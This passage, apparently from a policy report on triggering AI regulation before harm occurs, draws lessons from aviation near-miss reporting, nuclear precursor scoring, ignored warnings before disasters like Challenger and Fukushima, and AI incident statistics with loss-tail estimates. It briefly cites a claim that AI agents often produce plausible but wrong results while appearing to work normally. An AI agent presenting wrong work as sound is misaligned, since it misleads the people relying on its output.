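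So lowering a law's harm threshold to catch more small accidents will not necessarily produce better warnings. If every injury counts, most reports will be about slips and cuts. A list of particular dangerous events, like the one for American mines, gives regulators fewer reports and probably better ones, but someone has to know which events to list.

### How aviation gets people to report near misses

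A near miss that shares its causes with large accidents can help prevent them only if someone reports it. Pilots have good reasons not to, since a near miss is often their own mistake and they could lose their licence. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with this by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish mistakes.

The system began in 1976, after an airliner hit a hill near Washington that another airline's crew had narrowly missed six weeks earlier. That crew's airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect reports of such incidents itself. Pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend them, so the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over.

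A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant who notices something unsafe sends NASA a report. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter to ask for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, stamped as proof that the report arrived. NASA keeps no record of who sent the report. If the danger looks urgent, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else could fix it. The rest goes into a public database that researchers and airlines can search.

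Reporters also get limited immunity. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish the people who sent them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar. In that case it can record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if

- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days
- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
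- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years

For instance, a pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs 300 metres too high can report it and keep flying, but one who deliberately buzzes a beach gets no protection. The stamped strip gives the first pilot a strong reason to report even a mistake that might have gone unnoticed, because the pilot can't know whether it showed up on radar.

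People have sent NASA well over a million reports, and the system is a model for similar ones in medicine and rail. But NASA cannot order anyone to fix the problems reported. The reports are also a poor measure of how often dangers occur, because they are voluntary. A rise in reports about a runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or just that a pilots' newsletter has mentioned it. NASA warns database users about this.

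Pilот reports are an awkward basis for a pre-harm trigger. Pilots report incidents because they face very few consequences for doing so. If a certain number of reports automatically brought expensive new duties for their airline, the airline would have a reason to discourage them. The reporting system works best for finding out what can go wrong, and a regulator who wants to act on a particular danger has to investigate it separately.

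### How close a reactor came to an accident

The nuclear industry has far fewer events than aviation but much more detailed models of each plant, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to score near misses. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, after an expert review recommended that the commission pay more attention to what had gone wrong at plants.

The law requires nuclear plants to report certain failures, whether or not they hurt anyone. Analysts enter each serious failure into a model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor's core. They mark whatever broke as "failed" and leave everything that worked at its usual chance of failure. The model then calculates the conditional probability of core damage given those failures.

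Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid and must rely on two emergency generators. Each has a 3 percent chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 10 percent chance that operators will not restore power before the core overheats. (Real models have thousands of combinations and also allow for faults that disable both generators at once.) Ordinarily, the chance of core damage after losing the grid would be

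0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00009

or about one in 11,000. Now suppose that the grid fails and one generator really doesn't start. The other one works, and nobody is in danger for long. The score is

1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

or about one in 330. The second generator worked, but analysts still count the 3 percent chance that it would not have.

They can also score a fault that never met an emergency. Suppose an inspector finds that one generator had been broken for 30 days, during which the grid was fine. If the plant loses the grid about once in 33 years, there was a 0.25 percent chance of losing it in those 30 days. The fault therefore increased the chance of core damage by

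0.0025 × (0.003 − 0.00009) ≈ 0.000007

or about one in 140,000. The broken part is the same in both cases, but the first event came about 400 times closer to an accident. The programme generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressurised water. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, so the event would not have set off a harm trigger, however low its threshold. The commission's analysts estimated that the hole, together with weaknesses in the emergency cooling system, had raised the probability of core damage by about 0.006, which is six times the level for a significant precursor.

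Unlike a count of accidents, scores like these can be used to estimate how often a catastrophe would happen even if none has happened yet. If an industry had 20 precursors a year with an average score of one in 10,000, the scores would add up to 0.002 a year, or roughly one core-damage accident every 500 years. The sum is rough because some events overlap, and it covers the chance of core damage, not the amount of radiation that would escape. But it is based on actual failures, and it gives most weight to the few that came closest to disaster.

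The score depends on the plant model, so analysts may miss a sequence that the model leaves out. Critics of nuclear safety analysis complain that it omits external causes, and that omission would make a precursor look safer than it was. The method also requires a technology that engineers understand well enough to estimate how likely each remaining safeguard was to fail. Without those estimates, how close an event came to a large accident is a matter of opinion.

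### Why a lucky escape can make people bolder

A near miss shows people that something went wrong and that no harm resulted. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested which of these two facts people respond to. Participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it through a forecast storm, which might wreck its wheels, or stop and wait. All of them got the same forecast and the same information about the risk, but only some were told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed.

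The participants who knew about the escapes were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley attributed this mainly to the same probability of damage feeling less threatening, rather than to participants calculating a lower probability.

Some relaxation after a safe outcome can be reasonable. If someone thinks the chance of damage in each storm is equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent, their average estimate is 25 percent. Three safe trips should lower that estimate to about 17 percent, because three safe trips are much more likely if the lower figure is right. But people who already know the probability should not change their estimate, and the experiment tested something closer to this second case. The participants were also playing a game in which nobody could die, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a real control room.

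A related experiment suggests that organisations may reward managers after near misses, which would give those managers little reason to identify them as near misses. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe asking students and NASA staff, among others, to rate a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft to save time. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a design fault appeared but did no damage because of the spacecraft's lucky position relative to the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the plain success, and lower after the failure, although the manager's decisions were the same in every version.

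How people respond to a near miss depends on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used situations such as a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane. People took fewer precautions when they saw a past escape as a disaster that did not happen, but more when they saw it as one that almost happened. Even if the house is undamaged, a tree lying across the neighbour's car makes the danger much easier to imagine.

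Airlines show a similar difference outside the laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested whether American commercial airlines had fewer accidents after an accident or a near miss, using data from 1990 to 2007. Their regression, designed for counts of rare events, compared each airline with its own record at other times so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the results.

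Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. An engine fire, for example, is alarming, while a plane that rolls slightly past a stopping point on an empty taxiway may seem unimportant, even if the same confusion could put it in front of a landing aircraft on another day.

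This was an observational study of rare events, so something other than learning could explain part of the result. For instance, a regulator may have pressed airlines harder after the frightening incidents. That would still support the practical conclusion that near misses lead to improvement when somebody recognises how bad they could have been. The nuclear programme scores events to identify how bad they could have been, and an event that looked dull to everyone present can still be scored at one in 300.

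The findings also give reason to doubt that an industry will learn from small accidents over time. When an accident ends well, the people involved may conclude that their safeguards work. After Texas City, the Baker panel warned that years without a process accident can make people complacent until they "forget to be afraid". An industry with many near misses and no system for judging them could therefore end up less careful than one with no near misses.

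### Who reports, and what a trigger does to the reports

Under-reporting affects almost all of this evidence. Yorio and Moore list it among the limits of their mining study. Rebbitt reports that American injury rates have fallen much faster than death rates since the 1990s, and that some researchers attribute the difference mainly to poor injury reporting. Deaths are hard to hide, but a supervisor can send an employee with a cut hand home and record the absence as a day off.

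A rule triggered by the number of reports could therefore apply to the most honest company, just as close monitoring can make an AI developer look more dangerous than its rivals.

Aviation and nuclear power get people to report problems in different ways. Aviation ensures that people suffer little for reporting, which is the same idea behind the safe harbours that Kara proposes for AI developers. Nuclear plants have a legal duty to report, and the regulator stations its own inspectors at every plant, which makes it risky to stay silent. Aviation's approach brings in mistakes that no inspector would see, such as a pilot's momentary confusion about an altitude. The nuclear approach is a better basis for imposing duties because it doesn't rely on the company's goodwill, but it needs inspectors who can walk around the plant and recognize a fault.

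## Disasters with ignored warnings and disasters without any

An engineer who recognises a near miss may have no power to change anything. Somebody had described the danger in writing before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Paris and Fukushima and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in two cases more than eight years earlier. None of the events that prompted these warnings had killed anyone, so a harm-triggered rule would not have applied to any of them, even with a threshold of one death.

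### A valve that stuck open nine times

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. But the gauge that operators were watching showed the water level rising, so they cut back the emergency pumps when the reactor needed more water. The reactor was unharmed because it was running at only about 9 percent power and somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes.

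On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake at nearly full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* says that a senior engineer at the company asked it to give operators more precise instructions 13 months before the accident. The Commission thought those instructions could have prevented the accident, but the request "fell between the cracks". An engineer at another power company raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to its customers. It also hadn't told them that these valves had stuck open nine times at plants it designed.

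One of those nine failures was at Three Mile Island itself, a year before the accident. Afterwards, the plant's owner installed a control-room light to help operators see whether the valve had closed. But the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it, which added to the confusion in 1979.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required quality checks only on equipment it classified as "safety-related", which did not include the valve. At Three Mile Island, staff with no nuclear training sorted the news from other plants, and it could take months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The commission's precursor programme, which might have given the Davis-Besse event a high score, did not start until 1979.

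### A fix that nobody had to make

On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 left Detroit with a badly latched cargo door. The agent who closed it had forced the handle down with his knee. Near Windsor, Ontario, at about 3,600 metres, the door blew off. The loss of pressure in the hold made the cabin floor above it collapse, which damaged the control cables in the floor. The crew landed the plane, partly by steering with the engines. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973).

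Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo door had already blown off during certification tests in 1970.

The NTSB responded quickly, recommending two changes on 6 July in its *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972). It wanted the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to make it physically impossible to stow the door handle unless the locking pins were in place, and to add vents between the hold and the cabin so that the loss of a door would put less strain on the floor.

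But the NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA, which can order them, had drafted an emergency directive on the door. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) reports that a conversation between the head of the FAA and the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division cut this process short. McDonnell Douglas would instead send airlines its own instructions for modifying the doors, which the FAA would not make compulsory.

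On 27 June, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, wrote in a memo that DC-10 cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years, and that he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the memo on.

Just under 21 months later, on 3 March 1974, the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. All 346 people on board died, making it one of the deadliest crashes in history. France's accident investigators, the BEA, explain that far more people were sitting above the hold than in 1972, so the collapsing floor did more damage and the crew lost control. The mechanical failure was nearly identical to the one in 1972, which caused only a few minor injuries, and much of the difference in harm came from the number of passengers in the rear seats.

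Three days later the FAA ordered airlines to modify the doors. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) calls this the FAA's first mandatory action on the problem and notes that it fell short of what the board had asked for in 1972. The FAA soon required a better lock, and in 1975 it ordered stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-body airliners.

The FAA says it is unclear whether a directive in 1972 would have prevented the crash, because maintenance records wrongly showed that the manufacturer had made all the modifications to this aircraft, when it had left out a support plate. That is a fair point about the door, but floor vents might have saved the aircraft even with the door gone. The FAA had told the NTSB in 1972 that complete venting might not be feasible, and the NTSB had answered that partial venting would still help.

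The FAA did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989, after a Boeing 747 lost one near Hawaii and nine passengers died. A similar incident had occurred on a 747 in 1987, and the NTSB listed the slow response to it as a contributing cause of the 1989 accident. The BEA also compares the DC-10 crashes with those of the Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019. The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people, so even a harm trigger with a high threshold would have fired, but the second killed 157 people less than five months later, during the response lag.

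### A rule that NASA waived

On the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against leaks of hot gas, the second as a backup for the first. A test in 1977 showed that pressure made the joint open slightly, although its designers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected it to close. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". A memo in January 1978 warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". Its author got no answer and wrote again a year later.

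On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned into a primary O-ring. The damage was the worst that engineers ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint, and nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight.

In this case a pre-harm trigger did fire. NASA required most flight systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that a mission could end safely after one failure. In the summer of 1982, after further tests, managers at Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and in December they reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so NASA waived it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the shuttle could fly. The official who signed it denied this and said people in the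 programme considered the booster one of their least worrying components.

Engineers then began to treat damage as normal, although the original design had allowed for no burning. After more burning in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 2.29 mm. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 2.41 mm missing, so NASA concluded in its problem record that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches".

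One of the safety checks was probably making the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians forced air between the two rings to test for leaks, and this could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. NASA raised the test pressure in early 1984. According to the Commission's table, gas damaged or heated rings in the main booster joints on one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen.

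The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. Challenger launched the next morning, 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. The temperature at the joint was 31°F (about −1°C), while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's first written advice not to launch below 53°F. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion between Marshall and Thiokol.

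NASA's rule would have worked only if somebody other than the managers of the programme had been able to refuse the waiver.

### A tsunami estimate

The warning before Fukushima was a forecast. In 2002 a Japanese government panel said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used this to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of less than six metres, and its main buildings stood ten metres above the sea.

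TEPCO's managers doubted the forecast and asked a professional engineering society to study the method. TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the plant and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government attributes one worker's death to radiation, while officials in Fukushima have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its hardships.

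Even if TEPCO had reported the estimate promptly, the regulator would have had no clear legal power to make an existing plant meet a new standard. Japan introduced that power in June 2012. The following month, a parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and criticised how close the regulator was to the industry.

It is less certain that acting on the estimate would have prevented the accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable, because the real tsunami was much larger than the forecast one and came from a different direction. A sea wall built for the forecast would probably not have kept the water out. But TEPCO could have made the generator rooms watertight or put spare generators on higher ground, and the effectiveness of those measures depends much less on the wave's exact size and direction.

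### When the tests gave no warning

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was 15 megatons, although the bomb's designers had expected about 6. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. Fallout landed on more than 200 people in the Marshall Islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

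A trigger based on near misses would not have fired, because there had been none. America's first full-scale hydrogen device, in 1952, used liquid deuterium and no lithium, so it could not have revealed the error. A threshold for explosive power would have fired, since even the expected yield was enormous, but any precautions based on that yield would have been too small. An allowance for error in the calculation would have helped more. The Americans left the people of Rongelap at home in 1954, although they had moved them to another atoll in 1946 before tests of bombs several hundred times weaker.

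TGN1412 was a drug meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as high as the one doctors gave to six healthy men in London on 13 March 2006. Within about 90 minutes the men became violently ill, and their organs began to fail. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

Here the government had regulated before any harm occurred. The company had done the required tests, and British officials had approved the trial. The animal tests were misleading because some of the monkeys' immune cells lack the receptor the drug acts on in people. The usual laboratory test on human cells had also missed the reaction. Scientists later reproduced the reaction by fixing the drug to a surface before adding the cells.

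So a trigger based on those test results would not have fired, but one based on how little anybody knew could have, because the drug stimulated the immune system in a way nobody had tried in people. Later that year, a British expert group recommended that doctors base the first dose of such a drug on the smallest amount likely to have any effect, and that they treat one volunteer first, then wait before treating the others. The doctors in London had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, and all six men had received the drug before anyone understood how ill the first would become. Waiting would probably have limited the harm to one man. Years later, researchers in Russia gave volunteers the same drug, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and saw no such reaction.

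Even so, the trial limited the harm to six men, the only people who had taken the drug. The maker of the 1937 sulfa drug, by contrast, had sold it to the public without testing it on anyone. Exposing only a few people at first limits the damage even when nobody knows what the danger is, provided that the harm cannot spread beyond them. Fallout from Bravo spread beyond the test's participants, so having few of them did not limit the harm.

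### Laws that followed disasters

Some harm triggers have worked. The first deaths from the sulfa drug came in autumn 1937, and President Roosevelt signed the new drug law about eight months later, in June 1938. Under the old law, officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the maker had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

The 1938 law prevented much of the next disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors gave to pregnant women for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide before its maker withdrew it from the West German market in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used the 1938 law to refuse approval until the company seeking to sell it there provided better evidence of safety. That company had still given samples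 to more than a thousand doctors, supposedly for research, and the FDA identified 17 affected American children.

Congress passed a stricter law in October 1962, less than 11 months after the German withdrawal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and already had a bill. The law is best known for requiring companies to prove that drugs are effective, although nobody had doubted that thalidomide was an effective sedative. Two other provisions were much closer to what had gone wrong. The law made companies get patients' consent in trials, and it ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

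Europe responded to a far smaller toll, though more slowly. On 10 July 1976, a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud of highly toxic dioxin. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people developed a disfiguring skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700. The European Community adopted the Seveso Directive in June 1982, almost six years later, and gave its members until 1984 to comply. An explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974, which killed 28 workers, had already made some governments want stricter rules.

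The Seveso rules now apply according to how much of a dangerous substance a site holds, whether or not it has caused harm. Under the current version, a site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and one with at least 25 tonnes must also submit a detailed safety report. These limits are much like capability thresholds for AI, although chlorine is easier to measure than AI capabilities. The rules have not prevented every disaster. In 2001 an explosion at a Toulouse fertiliser plant covered by the rules killed about 30 people, and the European Union then tightened the limits for ammonium nitrate.

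The drug laws also required checks in advance instead of waiting for harm. In all these cases, harm occurred once and led to a rule that applies before harm occurs. For AI, the value of responding this way depends mostly on how bad the first disaster is.

### Why the response is so uneven

A disaster's death toll is a poor predictor of the law that follows. Congress had a drug bill ready in both 1937 and 1961, while the Seveso Directive had to be negotiated among nine, and later ten, countries. *Policy Shock*, a book on regulation after crises, also stresses that people have to agree on what went wrong before they can agree on a remedy. After Fukushima, Germany decided within months to close all its reactors by 2022, while France kept most of its electricity nuclear. The German government saw a danger in nuclear power itself, whereas the French government saw a danger in plants with poor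 defences.

*Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert agencies that investigate crises and propose reforms. These would help find causes, but the DC-10 case shows that this is not always enough. The NTSB was such an agency and had found the right fix within a month.

Treaties depend on even more conditions. Three Mile Island led to no new treaty because the harm stayed inside the United States and American regulators could deal with it. Chernobyl's fallout crossed many borders, and nobody could dispute its source. The Soviet Union and the Western powers already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had staff who could draft a treaty. This helped governments adopt the notification treaty, and another on assistance, within five months. Fukushima had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary action plan. COVID-19 did far more damage than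 any nuclear accident, but countries disagreed about its origin, and the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic treaty until 2025.

Chemists warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments had signed a framework agreement to protect the ozone layer two months earlier, and DuPont, a leading producer of the chemicals, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. In September 1987, governments responded to the measured loss by agreeing on the Montreal Protocol, without waiting for a count of skin cancers. This is a good precedent for rules triggered before harm occurs, but the treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and the industry spent much of that time opposing regulation.

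AI has no equivalent of the atomic agency, and an accident involving several companies' systems could be much harder to trace than fallout. So even a frightening accident might lead to national laws but no treaty.

### Warnings that came to nothing

These cases are all famous, so they can't show how often disasters have warnings or how often people ignore warnings. Investigators search the files for warnings after a disaster, but they rarely search the files of companies where nothing happened.

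Hindsight also changes how a warning looks, so a memo that predicts an explosion seems very different after the explosion. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, and they judged that outcome to have been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

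Suppose that engineers in an industry write 2,000 memos a year warning of a catastrophe, and that one catastrophe happens every ten years, always after such a memo. Investigators will find an ignored warning every time. But only one memo in 20,000 comes before a catastrophe, and a rule that stopped work after each memo would be wrong 19,999 times out of 20,000. If a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the average memo justifies spending

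$1 billion / 20,000 = $50,000

on prevention. That would pay for rewriting a confusing instruction but not for grounding a fleet.

Some warnings deserve a much stronger response than the average one. By early 1979 Babcock & Wilcox's valves had stuck open nine times without a serious accident. If each failure had the same chance of causing an accident, nine harmless failures were still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance as high as 28 percent per failure. Clearer instructions would have cost very little, so Babcock & Wilcox should have sent them even without knowing what would happen at Three Mile Island. The case for grounding the shuttle in 1982 was harder to make, because NASA had given hundreds of other parts the same critical classification, and a rule against flying with any of them would have ended the programme.

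Leaving out uneventful cases can also hide a real danger. The Rogers Commission plotted O-ring damage against temperature twice, first for only the flights with damage and then for all flights. In the main booster joints, damage or heating had occurred at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, which suggests no strong pattern. Adding the trouble-free flights makes the danger of cold obvious. All four flights below 65°F had some damage or heating, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

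Warnings that people acted on successfully also go uncounted. Few people outside Japan know that the 2011 tsunami also hit the Tokai nuclear plant, farther down the coast from Fukushima. A few years earlier, the local government had published a higher tsunami estimate, and the plant's owner had built a taller wall, about six metres high, around its emergency pumps. The water reached roughly 5.4 metres. Some got in where work was unfinished and disabled one pump, but the others kept running and the reactor shut down safely.

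To know which warnings to act on, a regulator needs a record of near misses that includes those that weren't followed by a disaster. Aviation and nuclear regulators try to keep such records.

| Case | Earlier warning, or harm that led to a law | Time until the accident or law | Toll | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Stuck valve at Davis-Besse | 18 months | No immediate deaths; about half the core melted | The designer did not pass the warning to operators |
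| Paris DC-10 crash, 1974 | Door failure near Windsor | Just under 21 months | 346 deaths | The FAA left the fix voluntary |
| Challenger, 1986 | Joint test in 1977; O-ring damage in flight from 1981 | Over 8 years; over 4 years | 7 deaths | NASA waived its own rule |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate in 2008 | About 3 years | 1 death attributed to radiation; over 2,000 linked to the evacuation | TEPCO delayed, and the regulator had no clear power over old plants |
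| Castle Bravo, 1954 | None | – | 1 death; over 200 islanders exposed to fallout | Designers overlooked a reaction and allowed too little for error |
| TGN1412 trial, 2006 | None; the tests looked safe | – | 6 men seriously ill | The tests misled regulators, but the trial was small |
| US drug law, 1938 | Poisonous sulfa drug | About 8 months | Over 100 deaths | Congress had a bill ready |
| US drug law, 1962 | Thalidomide | Under 11 months from the German withdrawal | Over 10,000 babies worldwide; 17 identified in the US | The 1938 law had limited the harm, and Congress had a bill ready |
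| Seveso Directive, 1982 | Dioxin release in Italy | Almost 6 years | No immediate deaths; nearly 200 people with skin disease | European countries had to agree on common rules |

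## Whether AI failures would follow a heavy-tailed distribution

The likely severity of the first AI disaster depends on how AI failures vary in size, and small failures are useful warnings only if they share causes with large ones. AI incident databases now hold well over a thousand cases, but these aren't enough to settle either question. Evidence about how AI systems fail is more useful.

### What the incident records show

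The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the harm done by incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports. Each incident is rated for severity from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June 2026. The largest group, with 567 incidents, involves malicious actors, and another 314 involve failures or limitations of AI systems.

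For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. Heavy-tailed and thin-tailed distributions would both produce many small events and a few large ones. Telling them apart requires knowing how much worse a 5 is than a 2, but the ratings rank incidents by severity without measuring the differences between them. For physical harm, the tracker gives a 2 to a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear repellent in 2018 and sent 24 workers to hospital, and a 4 to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

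Suppose somebody tried to estimate the tail exponent, α, from the financial ratings anyway. At most 332 incidents can have a rating of 2 or more, and the ten with a 5 are about 3 percent of those. If a 5 begins at a loss k times as large as a 2 does, a power law gives

α = ln(332/10) / ln k

| Where a 5 begins, compared with a 2 | α | Chance that an event above the threshold is more than 1,000 times the threshold |
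|---|---|---|
| 10 times the loss | 1.5 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 100 times the loss | 0.76 | 1 in 190 |
| 1,000 times the loss | 0.51 | 1 in 33 |

The first of these tails is lighter than the tail for terrorist attacks, and the last is heavier than that for nuclear accidents. The ratings give no reason to prefer either the first or the last.

Giudici and his co-authors calculate how unevenly incidents spread across the severity levels, rather than treating the ratings as amounts. Environmental harm is the most concentrated of the ten kinds, but it also has the lowest direct ratings. Its index is high because nearly every incident has the same low rating, which is almost the opposite of a dangerous tail. The researchers warn that a high index does not mean greater severity.

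The ratings are also unreliable. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently, partly because their information is incomplete.

Severity scores can mislead, as a study of automated vehicles shows. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The database classed 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, so 96 percent fell into the lowest two classes. But the score measures the effect on national security, and neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 counts as severe. Only one of the three substantial incidents was a crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The other two involved a navigation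 app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software.

Press coverage is a poor measure even of the number of accidents. California makes companies that test automated vehicles report every collision, and Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the press-based database month by month. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. After Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, while the number of incidents in the press-based database rose.

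Journalists are also more likely to report large accidents, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose an accident ten times as large is twice as likely to get into the news. The chance of coverage then rises with size to the power 0.3, and a true α of 1 will look like 0.7. Harm can also go unrecorded, sometimes on a large scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies settle many cases out of court, and that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) often produce plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally.

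Better reporting would not solve the problem that AI keeps changing. According to the same report, the length of the tasks that agents can finish on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows about 500-fold in three years, so a three-year record mixes incidents from very different systems. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent over the period. This drop in frequency is encouraging, though the data are noisy, but it does not show how large the worst cases could be.

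### Building a distribution from scenarios

Insurers usually base prices on past claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that no systematic claims history exists for AI agents, so it estimates the size of losses from scenarios and uses losses in other fields only to check the scale. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) similarly notes that nobody has the data to estimate how strongly users' losses are linked in catastrophes that hit many of them together, so analysts have to use data from events such as cloud outages.

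The scenario method that Carpenter and colleagues propose in *Dark Speculation* has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers what they would lose in an imaginary attack that it describes in detail. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the Treasury specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

For AI, the underwriters would estimate how often each written scenario might happen in a year (λ) and how much it would cost (L). The organisers would publish the result and commission another scenario. After several rounds,

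expected loss a year = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

Carpenter and colleagues don't put numbers on any AI scenario, but a made-up example shows how sensitive the method is to which scenarios the underwriters consider and how likely they think each one is. Suppose they consider a $2 billion software failure once in ten years, a $100 billion cyberattack once in 200 years and a $5 trillion pandemic once in 10,000 years. The expected loss is $0.2 billion + $0.5 billion + $0.5 billion = $1.2 billion a year. The total rises to $5.7 billion if they decide that the pandemic is a once-in-1,000-years event, and falls to $0.7 billion if nobody thinks of the pandemic.

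The choice of pandemic estimate also changes the shape of the tail. A power law through the smallest and largest scenarios has an exponent α of about 0.9 with the first estimate and 0.6 with the second. The exponent therefore depends mainly on the pandemic's frequency, which nobody can check against experience.

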